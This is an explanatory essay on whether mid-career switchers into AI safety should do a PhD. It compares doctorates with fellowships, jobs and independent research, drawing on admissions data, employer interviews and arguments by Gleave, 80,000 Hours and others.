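# Should mid-career switchers into AI safety do a PhD?

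## The choice a mid-career switcher faces

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether the systems pursue aims their developers did not intend or people misuse them. It includes technical research on AI models and governance, which is work on the laws, standards and institutions around them. Mid-career switchers, who come to the field after several years in another profession, have to decide how much retraining they need. The longest option is a doctorate (PhD), which takes roughly five years and is usually in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems. They can instead enter through a job, a short funded placement or independent projects, and learn along the way.

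In the forum post *Seeking advice on careers in AI Safety*, a laid-off software engineer with four years of experience and an economics degree asked whether to go back to school for technical work, look for a safety job immediately, or leave software to become an advocate. One reply recommended taking an undemanding software job and replicating a few safety papers in the engineer's spare time. That is sensible for someone who wants to build experiments, but it wouldn't be enough preparation for running a university laboratory, so the right choice depends largely on which job the person wants.

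### The jobs and what they ask for

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, draws its main distinction between research leads and research contributors. Leads generate and select research ideas, set a direction and supervise others, while contributors mainly carry out projects whose direction others have set. Leads need research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Contributors to experimental work need above all to program very well, and many are engineers by title who write the software that trains, tests and inspects AI models. Theoretical research, which is mostly mathematics and careful argument about future systems, has fewer openings for either role.

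Governance work also divides into researching policy options and advocating for policies or putting them into practice, a distinction made in 80,000 Hours' 2017 review *Machine Learning PhDs*. Operations staff handle hiring, budgets and events. Research managers do a related job, keeping technical researchers focused and productive without directing the science. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* lists research management alongside event planning and course teaching.

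Only a professorship normally requires a doctorate, though some other technical research posts do too, according to 80,000 Hours. The vast majority of research leads hold one, but a contributor can become a lead without it, and some large AI companies no longer distinguish clearly between the two roles. Engineering and operations employers do not usually ask for a doctorate. Governance employers vary. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a forum post from late 2024, describes government agencies as caring much more about credentials than small start-ups do.

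### What a machine-learning doctorate involves

The length of a PhD depends on the country and on luck. *Optimizing Your Machine Learning PhD Applications for Success*, a personal guide to admissions, gives a range of three to seven years and an average of five. In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours put American programmes at five to six years and British ones at about four. British programmes are shorter partly because they consist only of research and often expect a master's, whereas students can enter American programmes with only a bachelor's and spend much of their first two years in class. A switcher who would need a master's first therefore saves less time by going to Britain than these figures suggest.

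Georgia Tech's *Machine Learning PhD Handbook* (2026) describes the American version. Students take four core courses, five electives, two courses in a subject outside machine learning and a short course on research conduct. In the second year they sit a qualifying exam, for which they spend a semester reviewing four or five influential works in their area. They propose a thesis in the fourth year, then write and defend it, and the university can dismiss anyone who hasn't finished after eight years. Teaching takes place only on campus, according to Georgia Tech's *Program FAQ*, so a switcher who lives elsewhere has to move to Atlanta. Staff decide case by case, after the student has enrolled, whether earlier classes count towards the degree.

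Each student works under a supervisor, a professor who guides the research and often pays for it. Georgia Tech expects students to find one within three years, and either side may end the arrangement at any time. How much a student learns depends heavily on the supervisor. Since supervisors are hard to judge from outside, 80,000 Hours recommends asking current and former students frank questions.

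American computer science departments pay their doctoral students. *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, a guide by a professor who has read thousands of applications, put the usual amount at about $30,000 before tax for the academic year in 2022 and advises refusing unfunded offers. The money comes from a fellowship, teaching, or the supervisor's research grant. The professor suggests applicants keep in mind that a student costs roughly $300,000 over five years, which a supervisor must be willing to raise.

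Most American PhD programmes admit students once a year, so anyone who misses the December 2026 round will have to wait until autumn 2028 to begin. Departments at Georgia Tech, for example, close applications between 1 and 15 December for a start the following autumn. American universities typically decide in late January or February, and applicants have until 15 April to reply. A commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* mentions that some British programmes have spring deadlines for people who bring their own funding. According to the post, applying costs around $80 per programme and takes between a few days and a few weeks of full-time work, which is a small commitment given that applicants can decline any offer.

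### Getting in

Admissions committees look for evidence that an applicant can already do research. 80,000 Hours estimated that a candidate for a top-20 machine-learning programme would probably need something like a first-author paper at a workshop (a smaller meeting with a lower bar than the main conference) and a third-author paper at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. The candidate would also need references, probably from machine-learning academics.

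That estimate dates from about 2023, and there seems to be no direct update of it. The limited evidence available suggests that the bar is higher now. In its 2017 advice, 80,000 Hours hoped for one or two publications but still counted a finished, unpublished paper as useful. By 2025 the personal guide *Grad School Admissions* (2025) advised applicants to aim for good first-author publications. On The GradCafe's *Carnegie Mellon University* page, where applicants post their results anonymously, one post quotes a 2024 rejection letter mentioning more than 620 applications for the university's machine-learning doctorate. A year later another applicant reported on The GradCafe that the same programme had rejected a candidate with two first-author papers, one in a *Nature*-family journal. Anonymous posts are weak evidence, and a single rejection can have many causes, but on paper this candidate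 was well above the 2023 estimate.

Places have also become scarcer in the United States. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that new full-time enrolment in science, engineering and health graduate programmes fell by about 10% between 2024 and 2025, based on federal survey data that include master's students. Doctoral entrants alone fell by 9.9%, to 46,264, according to the Chinese news report *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* (周, 2026). It also cites an Association of American Universities survey, which found that 55 large research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than the year before. Part of the fall is due to uncertainty about federal research money, because departments that cannot count on their grants hesitate to promise students five years of pay. Some of the cuts are now being reversed.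 *FAS to Restore Ph.D. Admissions to 80 Percent of Historical Levels* (Gerstein, 2026) reports that Harvard's arts and sciences faculty, which had roughly halved its doctoral places, will restore them to 80% of historical levels in the current round.

None of these figures is specific to machine learning, and none shows how many people applied for each place. Still, the 2023 estimate is better read as a minimum for a well-known programme than as a target. Less selective universities admit people with weaker records, although *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* observed in 2021 that AI faculty everywhere were choosing students as if their university were one tier higher.

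Most switchers have no machine-learning papers, which adds a stage before the five-year doctorate. 80,000 Hours warns that an applicant may well have to spend a year or two as a research assistant first to earn the publications and references, and those posts are competitive too.

### The other ways in

A switcher can apply directly for a contributor, engineering, governance or operations job, and 80,000 Hours has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. A fellowship is a funded, mentored research placement of a few months, and employers often use fellowships to find staff. Examples are MATS, a 12-week programme run by an independent organisation, and the Anthropic Fellows Program at the AI company Anthropic. Independent research means choosing and carrying out one's own projects, funded by savings or a grant, with no employer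 or supervisor. A research assistantship is a paid job on someone else's project, and it can lead to a contributor post or strengthen a doctoral application.

Most published advice on choosing among these routes is written for younger readers. The 2024 post on applying is for junior researchers. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, 2024), the best-known argument for the degree, presents it to early-career researchers as training for research leads. Fellowships also suit younger people better. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, points out that it is a lot to ask an established professional to quit a job and take a large pay cut for three months with no guarantee of work afterwards.

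In 80,000 Hours' *Ask a career advisor*, a software engineer close to 50 who was just starting a doctorate in computer science remarked that most of the organisation's advice seemed to be for younger people, and asked whether to carry on, change subject or drop out. The adviser suggested trying direct work on the problem first and keeping the doctorate in reserve. Successif, one of a few career-advice services that specialise in mid-career and senior people, had held over 400 sessions with more than 200 of them when it wrote *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*. The forum post *We need 40 000h or maybe even 20 000h* jokes about the lack of advice for older people, since 80,000 hours is roughly the length of a whole career and a switcher has already worked a good part of that.

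### Three switchers

Most of this advice is written for someone who is about 22 and has just finished a degree. Georgia Tech says that most of its applicants come straight from undergraduate study. A recent graduate typically has little money saved but nobody to support, knows professors who can write references, and has more than forty years of work ahead. Three invented but typical switchers differ from this graduate in ways that affect the decision.

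The first is a senior software engineer, aged 40, with a partner, two children and no publications. The engineer has savings but would give up a large salary. Median pay for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area was $222,000 in 2020, according to 80,000 Hours, or about seven times the doctoral stipend. *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* says that age itself is no obstacle, but that a student is unlikely to be able to support a family on the stipend without a better-paid partner. The engineer programs far better than the graduate and knows how to work on large systems, but admissions committees give only a little credit for that unless the work ties in directly with the proposed research. References are a weak point, because the people who know the engineer's work are managers, who often do not know how to write an academic letter. With one or two years of research experience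 to gain first, and five or six years of study after that, an engineer who starts at the end of 2026 would finish between the ages of 46 and 49. Retirement at 65 would leave 16 to 19 years of work, against about 37 for a graduate who finishes at 28. The value of those lost years depends heavily on how fast AI advances.

Next is a 35-year-old scientist with a doctorate in another field, such as physics or neuroscience. After spending their twenties on a stipend, the scientist probably has less saved than the engineer, and may have a young child. But the scientist already knows how to design a study, write it up and cope with its rejection, and has professors who can vouch for these skills. The scientist lacks practice in machine learning and a reputation among people in the field. With about thirty years left to work, the scientist has time for another degree, and many people have done a second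 doctorate in computer science, though some universities forbid it. It is less obvious why the scientist would want one, since the degree is usually meant to teach someone to do research independently, which the scientist can already do.

The policy or legal professional is 45, with a mortgage, teenage children and twenty years of work ahead. Their savings depend on whether they have worked at a law firm or a ministry. They can draft rules, negotiate and understand how an agency reaches a decision, skills that are hard to find in a new graduate. Their referees may be eminent but mean little to a safety organisation. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced people trying to enter the field, from backgrounds including policy, law and government, and with seven organisation leaders and recruiters. Three organisations reported trouble interpreting credentials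 from outside the field. A commenter with more than twenty years in public health wrote that several people had called former government employees too rigid and rule-bound for AI work, a description she did not recognise.

Most lawyers are unlikely to do a doctorate in machine learning, because it requires knowledge of probability, statistics, linear algebra and multivariable calculus. A lawyer who considers a doctorate is more likely to consider one in law, politics or economics. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2017 that economics might be the better choice for people who care more about AI policy or dislike programming.

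## The case for entering without a doctorate

People who advise switchers against a doctorate argue that safety employers hire anyone who can show good work, and that a switcher can produce that work in months. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a forum essay by a researcher who started a doctorate in Germany and quit, says that credentials matter very little in machine learning and AI safety. The researcher's examples are the heads of interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Google and Anthropic, neither of whom has a graduate degree. Two successful people are weak evidence about everyone else, but employers' statements and interviews with hiring managers give a broader picture.

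### What employers look for

Anthropic reports on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff had no prior machine-learning experience and about half have PhDs. It says it cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it", and advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé.

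Anthropic does not require a PhD. It is harder to tell whether one helps, because Anthropic doesn't say what share of its applicants have doctorates. Suppose that half of the people it hires have one. If only a tenth of applicants do, applicants with doctorates are nine times as likely to be hired as the others, but if half do, the two groups are equally likely to be hired. The share is probably below half, so people with doctorates are probably hired at a higher rate, though that may be because they were stronger candidates to begin with.

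The two halves may also overlap, since a physicist with a doctorate who had never trained a model would count in both. In principle, everyone who arrived without machine-learning experience could have had a PhD in another field. The figures are therefore less encouraging than they first look for the 40-year-old engineer, who has neither a doctorate nor machine-learning experience. They are more encouraging for the 35-year-old scientist, who already has a doctorate. The figures also cover all technical staff, many of whom do not work on safety.

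Anthropic advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have as much influence on the company's direction. Engineers there do a lot of research and are often first authors on its papers.

Individual job notices can look stricter. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, a notice from around January 2026 for a job developing new language models, lists an "advanced degree (MS or PhD)" among the qualifications. Further down, the only education requirement is a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and Anthropic encourages people who lack some of the qualifications to apply anyway. The company evidently likes advanced degrees for this job, but a master's would meet even the stricter qualification and takes much less time than a doctorate.

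In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field. The strongest evidence in a candidate's favour was that the employer, or a colleague whose judgement the employer trusted, had worked with the candidate directly. This counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

Senior researchers are in short supply and each can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need little supervision. A bad hire takes up time that senior researchers cannot spare, and a warm letter from an unknown professor does little to reduce that risk. MATS recorded one complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant". A frank assessment from a known safety researcher is much more persuasive. A doctorate under such a researcher would provide one, but a few months on a joint project might too.

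Employers told MATS in interviews that three months is often too short to distinguish someone who can work independently from someone who does well only under close supervision. This matters for anyone who plans to rely on a short placement, especially would-be research leads.

Engineers can also enter AI safety by building new safety methods into products, which large AI companies separate from research on those methods. This work takes senior software skills that people usually develop over years in industry, and the companies fill many of the posts from their own engineering staff. An experienced engineer might therefore do better to join such a company in an ordinary engineering job and move to safety work later, although the move is not guaranteed.

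Governance employers mostly lacked candidates who had both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong applicants did not know which agencies exist or how an executive branch differs from a legislature. They also lacked practice building relationships with opponents and accepting partial wins. MATS concluded that people learn much of this only by working in government, so the 45-year-old policy professional may already have experience that a new PhD graduate lacks.

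MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, with only a few governance interviews. It also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in concluding that employers value supervised trial periods. Still, the explanation is plausible, because employers in any small field with few managers would have reason to prefer people they know.

### What fellowships offer

Fellowships give outsiders a chance to work with the people whose references count. Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The program focused on helping mid-career technical professionals move into safety research, though people at any stage could apply. Anthropic hoped every fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

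The programme is now much larger and lasts four months. Anthropic mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Each fellow has about $15,000 a month to spend on the computing power needed to train and test models. Applicants do not need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and earlier fellows have come from fields such as physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Applications are rolling, but the deadline for the January 2027 cohort was 18 October.

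More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025. It lasts less than one academic year, yet over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts went on to work full-time at Anthropic.

By the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS had trained 446 fellows over four years with more than 100 mentors. The summer programme lasted 12 weeks and paid $15,000, plus $12,000 for compute. About three-quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. With the longest extension, a fellow gets about 15 months of mentored research, a quarter of the length of a five-year doctorate.

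MATS has since moved to three cohorts a year, and its autumn 2026 cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows received $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. MATS welcomes technical researchers without machine-learning experience, as well as policy professionals who write well, know how government works and understand AI systems well enough to engage with them.

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have helped found a start-up in the field. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, or on the related problem of keeping them under control. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's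 for another 40% and a PhD for 20%.

The survey supports the claim that people without doctorates can do this work, but the headline figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it includes the 29% who were researching independently. That could mean working on a funded project or filling time between applications. Only 49% had a job or internship in the field. Similarly, 68% had published alignment research, but the most common publication was a post on the web forum LessWrong.

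The response rate was 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in total. The share still working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if all the non-respondents left the field, to about 90%, if they all stayed. The true figure is probably nearer the top of that range, but people who are pleased with how things turned out are usually more willing to answer such surveys.

An outside estimate is similar. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, collected the profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and estimated that about 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. Clay calls the result directional because it rests on quick judgements without a formal definition of safety work. The data also include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. The two figures therefore share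 some weaknesses. About 11% of people in the dataset had gone on to another fellowship, so one fellowship does not always lead to a job.

Even a perfectly measured 80% wouldn't show how much the fellowships helped. MATS and Anthropic choose a few people from a large pool of applicants, and many of those chosen might have found safety work anyway. A fairer test would compare the fellows' careers with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. Neither organisation reports such a comparison alongside its results. MATS did ask alumni about their publications, and 78% said theirs possibly or probably would not have happened without the programme. But people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and the 78% includes those who answered only "possibly".

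Another problem with using these results against the doctorate is that some of the alumni were doing one. One respondent had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London to develop an idea from MATS, another was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, and a third was pausing a PhD to join Anthropic. The success of fellowships is good evidence that they are worth trying, but much weaker evidence about whether to do a doctorate as well.

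### What a doctorate may fail to teach

Other arguments concern the quality of the training. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* mainly argues that university researchers are too far from the systems they hope to make safe. People inside an AI company hear immediately when a safety problem arises and can put a solution into practice. Academics often have to guess which problems matter, and the need to publish draws them towards topics that make popular papers. A student can spend a year on a paper that no developer or official ever uses.

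Universities also have much less compute than companies, and usually no access to the inner workings of the most advanced models. Feedback tends to be slower too. A doctoral student may work alone for months, see a supervisor once a week and wait a long time to learn whether a project succeeded. The supervisor may not be an expert in the student's exact topic. Employees typically get more frequent comments from a manager and colleagues, although the researcher thinks a great mentor matters more than the type of institution.

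The researcher bases this on experience in Germany and is less confident about other countries. The essay also gives reasons for doing a doctorate, above all the freedom to pursue one's own ideas and watch them fail, which develops research taste. Someone who only carries out a manager's projects gets less of that practice.

In the comments, one reader recommends a PhD to anyone who wants to do research and can get a place. The reader argues that a doctorate is the easiest research funding to get for someone who does not already have one, and that a student can choose topics strategically and attend fellowships along the way. That flexibility is a good answer to the complaint about distance, provided that the supervisor agrees. One respondent to the MATS survey reported some strain with a supervisor after leaving for a while to work on something unrelated to the PhD. The reader's argument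 is less convincing for the 40-year-old engineer, who might first need one or two years of research experience to win the funding and has savings that could pay for a few months of independent work.

When another commenter asked how much the lack of compute matters, the researcher called it a medium-sized problem. Academics can test an idea on a small model, but someone with a larger budget must then like it enough to try it at full scale. The problem is smaller for some topics, including interpretability, theory and the design of tests for AI systems. Even so, the researcher had regularly dropped ideas for lack of compute. A student can avoid much of this difficulty by picking a suitable topic, so limited compute seems a better argument against particular doctorates than against doctorates in general.

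### The shorter routes are also hard to enter

All of this assumes that a switcher can get a job or a fellowship, and most applicants cannot. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in its first open round, in summer 2022, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Among applicants who completed every stage, the 2025 rate was about 7%. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, typically accepts around 3%. Each fellowship turns away hundreds and sometimes thousands of people, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post based on rejection letters from 20 organisations. Almost every letter suggested applying again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot's introductory courses, to the frustration of applicants who had already taken them.

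An applicant's chance of getting in can differ greatly from the average acceptance rate. Pivotal makes this point in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* and notes that its past fellows include software engineers with decades of experience. A discouraged applicant replied that the odds are probably very uneven, with a few exceptional people likely to get in and most others having almost no chance. Both can be right, but it is hard for switchers to work out which group they belong to, and rejection letters without specific feedback don't help much.

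Pivotal also offers a way to decide whether an application is worth the time. In essence, the applicant adds the stipend to the value they place on the experience, subtracts the income they would give up, multiplies the result by their chance of acceptance, and subtracts the cost of the hours spent applying. In one of its examples, a professional with a 10% chance of acceptance would give up £16,000 of income for a £7,500 stipend and an experience they value at £10,000. Acceptance would be worth £1,500 to this person, so a 10% chance of it is worth £150, which is less than the £180 cost of spending three hours on the application at £60 an hour.

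The 40-year-old engineer has more to lose, because nine weeks without pay would cost about $38,000 at the 2020 Bay Area median salary. To justify that cost, the engineer would have to value the experience itself at tens of thousands of dollars, which could make sense for someone who wants to change careers permanently.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how an applicant with no machine-learning experience on their résumé won a place in the autumn 2026 cohort, and gave up a place on a master's course to take it. They spent 35 to 40 hours applying. Eight of the nine mentor groups they approached turned them down, as did two other fellowships. The applicant had just graduated, but had already written three research papers in mathematics and automated planning. In that respect, their case is more like the 35-year-old scientist's than the engineer's.

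Direct applications can be just as discouraging for experienced people. In the recent interviews that found employers struggled to interpret credentials from outside the field, thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One employer received 670 applications for a single post. Seven of the people trying to enter no longer felt able to keep going, while three had won a transition grant or a paid fellowship. Most of these people came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems in the field, so frustrated applicants may be overrepresented.

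This is a serious objection to the promise of quick entry. It favours a doctorate only if doctoral places are easier to get, and the researcher who quit in Germany thinks they often are, at least outside the very best programmes. That may be true for a recent graduate with good references from professors, but it is doubtful for a switcher whose references come from managers. A doctorate in machine learning also wouldn't do much for someone who wants to manage an organisation's budget or brief a legislator.

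A 57-year-old urban planning consultant had spent about 740 hours trying to move into AI safety by the end of 2024, on courses, conferences, applications and some 140 short conversations with people in the field. That is about 18 weeks of full-time work, a small fraction of the time a doctorate takes. He received around 50 rejections before MATS hired him as its operations director in June 2025. By his own account, he had not substantially improved his core skills in that time, but he had gained an understanding of the field and met people in it who could vouch for him. He also had a supportive family, enough money and no deadline.

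An adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken with hundreds of would-be entrants is more optimistic, and thinks people from many backgrounds can make the move within three months if they are efficient and driven. The adviser suggests that they start with a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening and some weekend projects to find out what suits them. They then apply for fellowships and jobs, talk to people who do the work, and publish their own projects to get feedback early. Personal contacts help, but the adviser points out that many organisations hire people they have never met, often through paid tests that they mark anonymously.

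Almost everyone the adviser knows who found safety work this way followed similar steps. That is encouraging, but it leaves out how many people followed the same steps and found nothing. Three months is therefore better seen as a good outcome than a typical one, and the consultant needed well over a year.

The adviser also accepts that side projects may not be enough. People with little direct experience of the work they want may first need a year in a job outside AI safety, for example in software engineering, communications or a congressional office. The 40-year-old engineer already has that experience, and so does the policy professional if they look for governance work. A lawyer who wanted to do technical research would need at least a year, and probably more, because they would have to learn to program before anyone hired them to program.

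## The case for doing a doctorate

The safety researcher Adam Gleave makes the best-known argument for a doctorate, but it applies only to switchers who want to become research leads. Gleave did a PhD and enjoyed it, but he doesn't think most people in AI safety should do one. He thinks a future research contributor will learn faster as an engineer on a great team, and that a PhD is of limited use in communications, project management or operations.

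Gleave also gives a reason the field may not need many more leads. If existing approaches to safety are more or less good enough, the most valuable work may be implementing them on a large scale, which would take skilled contributors more than people with new ideas.

### How a doctorate can teach research taste

Researchers develop taste by proposing ideas, predicting which will work and finding out whether they were right. Testing a single idea can easily take six months, so someone who learned only from finished projects would get about ten lessons in five years.

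Gleave's main argument is that a good supervisor speeds this up. An experienced researcher can often tell immediately how promising an idea is, so a student who proposes one every week gets feedback about 250 times in five years. At first this mainly saves the student from dead ends. But the supervisor also explains each judgement, and the student gradually learns to predict them. Gleave suggests learning to predict the judgements of other professors and senior students too, since they approach problems differently. Eventually the student begins to disagree with the supervisor, which Gleave takes as a sign that the student is becoming a research lead.

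A supervisor's forecasts can be wrong, though, and a student who learns to imitate them will make the same mistakes. Having several mentors and finishing projects both help. Gleave warns that people who try to be purely an "ideas person" in a technical field rarely succeed. Strong engineers have an advantage because they can test more ideas in the same time, but they still have to learn from the results.

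Not every student gets this much feedback, and Gleave's argument applies only to those who do. 80,000 Hours warns that doing a PhD means working alone for long periods with very little supervision. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week.

Doctoral students learn to write for the wider machine-learning community and to defend their work when that community criticizes it. This matters for a research lead who wants to influence people outside AI safety. Supervisors have a reason to help, because universities judge them partly by how well their students do.

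Independent researchers have freedom but usually no mentor. Occasional comments on a draft are a poor substitute, and working alone is bad for motivation. Gleave thinks this may be only a modest disadvantage in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model, because experiments there produce results quickly. Theorists rarely get such quick feedback, so they need someone else's judgement more. According to 80,000 Hours, doctorates in mathematics or theoretical computer science are fairly common among theorists in industry.

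Research contributors usually have a manager to learn from, but at large companies senior staff often set the direction, so contributors get little practice in choosing it. Gleave sees a similar problem at safety non-profits, where the agenda is often fixed and colleagues may be too junior to teach much. Engineers at Anthropic are often first authors, but they did not necessarily choose the research question.

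Gleave accepts that a future lead would learn more on some engineering teams than in a doctorate. One self-taught researcher with no undergraduate degree published machine-learning papers without much mentoring and then joined OpenAI. The researcher has spent a lot of time exploring their own ideas and gets direct mentoring from a manager, but warns that their case is quite unusual.

### Why most research leads have doctorates

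80,000 Hours calls the PhD "practically the default" for future research leads, because its main benefit is probably practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. The guide also says that the vast majority of leads have a PhD, but it gives no figure, and most of the guide dates from 2023. *FAQ: Advice for AI alignment researchers* (Shah, 2021), by the safety researcher Rohin Shah, also describes a PhD in AI or a related subject as the typical route to a lead position. These accounts are not independent of Gleave's, because he based his definition of a research lead on Shah's and both men reviewed the 80,000 Hours guide.

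Even if the claim is correct, the training may not be the reason. Universities admit people who already show research ability, and many of them might have become leads anyway. Gleave says that most of the people he has seen study under flawed supervisors turned out to be fine researchers, but that the admissions process may explain much of this.

Employers may also treat the degree as evidence of ability, in which case it would help an applicant get a lead position even if it had taught them nothing. Shah notes that people can provide other evidence, since some without a PhD have become leads after making extensive research contributions.

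The field's history probably also explains part of the pattern. 80,000 Hours estimated that in 2022 only about 300 people were doing technical research on the most extreme risks from AI. MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, so its earliest fellows had less than two years to become research leads by 2023. Most people who were leads by then must have trained earlier, when there were few alternatives to a university. So we would expect most of them to have PhDs even if fellowships and jobs now train people just as well.

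There doesn't seem to be a recent count of research leads by education, which would help to settle this. The heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic reached the top without a graduate degree, but their cases don't show how often this happens. Even if most leads have PhDs, most people with PhDs do not become leads, and according to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, leading a new research agenda isn't even the most common path for them.

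Gleave's explanation of how people learn is therefore better evidence for doing a PhD than the share of leads who have one. Frequent criticism from an experienced researcher plausibly improves a person's judgement. But that is an argument for good mentoring, which some PhD students never get and some employees do.

### Poor supervisors, irrelevant topics and mental health

A commenter on Gleave's post objected that many doctorates teach bad research. The commenter said students often learn poor methods, write to sound clever rather than clear, and become possessive about ideas, and that some face incentives to commit fraud. They concluded that almost any other job would be better preparation for research than a doctorate without an honest and capable supervisor.

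Gleave agreed that students should avoid such supervisors, and said that some laboratories do ignore fraud or results that nobody can reproduce. But he argued that even an ordinary doctorate teaches useful habits. Students learn to compare a new method with a simple existing one, repeat each experiment with different random starting points, and report confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a result is. Without these precautions, a researcher may think that a safety technique works when it only did well in one lucky run. Gleave said that safety researchers who have neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring often skip these steps.

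This is a good reply to the claim that a PhD under a mediocre supervisor is worthless, but a weaker reason to spend five years on one, because a competent mentor could teach these habits in a few months. Students can also learn from classmates, lecturers and anonymous peer reviewers. Even so, Gleave thinks an engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

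The research may also have nothing to do with safety. A doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but Gleave says it teaches them very little about judging whether the result would matter. He recommends that students make up for this through safety workshops and internships. They can also write one- or two-page proposals for their best ideas and ask safety researchers whether the work would be useful, and other AI researchers whether it is feasible.

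In Gleave's plan, students can spend the first year or two learning to carry out projects by working on other people's ideas, even ones unrelated to safety. They then move on to their own ideas and later to a broader agenda. A 22-year-old may not mind starting this way, but someone who has left a career specifically to work on AI safety might find it hard to accept.

Gleave also calls graduate students' mental health "notoriously bad" and advises people at high risk to consider alternatives seriously. A commenter told him that almost everyone they knew who had decided against a PhD did so for personal reasons, such as fear of becoming depressed, or because they expected AI to advance soon, rather than because they doubted the training.

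He replied that much of the strain comes from open-ended research itself, since any research lead has to work for months without knowing whether an idea is good. From what he has seen, independent researchers and staff at some safety non-profits may struggle just as much, while people in more structured jobs often do better. If he is right, someone who would be miserable as a doctoral student might also be miserable as a research lead. A short research assistantship would be a fairly low-commitment way to find out.

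But some of the pressures come from the degree rather than from research itself. Doctoral students live on low pay for years and depend heavily on one supervisor's goodwill.

### Academic independence

According to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, doctoral students often have almost complete freedom to pursue their own ideas, with much more stable funding than independent researchers get from short grants. Gleave thinks a PhD is long enough to try at least two ambitious research agendas, though many students waste the opportunity on safe, minor projects.

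This freedom depends on the supervisor, who may be paying the student from a grant for particular work. It can also conflict with the training that Gleave describes, because a supervisor who leaves students alone also gives them the least feedback.

Another kind of independence is freedom from the interests of AI companies, and the case for it has become more prominent since the summer. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter published on 8 October, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio asks researchers at the leading companies to consider resigning. He argues that safety work there does too little to slow a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to sell. He accepts that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders.

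Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal, but the employer he describes in the letter is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. LawZero has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026). He writes that LawZero and similar organisations lack time and people. His criticism of companies is a reason to work elsewhere, possibly at a university, but it doesn't show that a switcher needs a doctorate first.

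Other researchers have found independence at non-profits. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Joe Benton explains why he is moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of companies' AI systems. He argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. A switcher who agrees could apply to an organisation like METR as well as to a university.

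Universities may still be important for governance. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas explain why they stayed in academia. They worry that as companies hire away professors and students, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. Officials do need advice from people who understand the technology and don't work for the companies they regulate. But outsiders see less of the technology. Chandar and Frazier point out that company researchers use models months ahead of those available to the public.

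### Where the credential matters

Someone who wants to be a professor needs a PhD. A professor can start a university safety group and train students, who may go on to do far more research than the professor could alone. This takes many years after the doctorate, so it is a more natural plan at 30 than at 45.

Government agencies care about credentials partly because they find it hard to judge technical skill. A safety start-up can ask an applicant to build something and have an expert look at the result. An agency with few experts may have to rely on the degree, so a doctorate can help an applicant more there than at an employer with more expertise.

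A technical PhD is a reasonable route into governance for some people. 80,000 Hours notes that governance work often benefits from technical training and industry experience, which most people lack. An engineer who wants to advise a regulator might therefore gain from a doctorate even if they never become a research lead, although years spent building AI systems would also provide some of that expertise.

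A US degree can also help people from other countries immigrate to the United States. One commenter on the 2024 post says American higher education is one of the easiest routes to long-term permission to work there, especially for people with an unusual work history, and that a funded PhD is far cheaper than almost any alternative. This is one person's opinion from 2024, so applicants would need to check the current visa rules first.

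### What changes for a switcher

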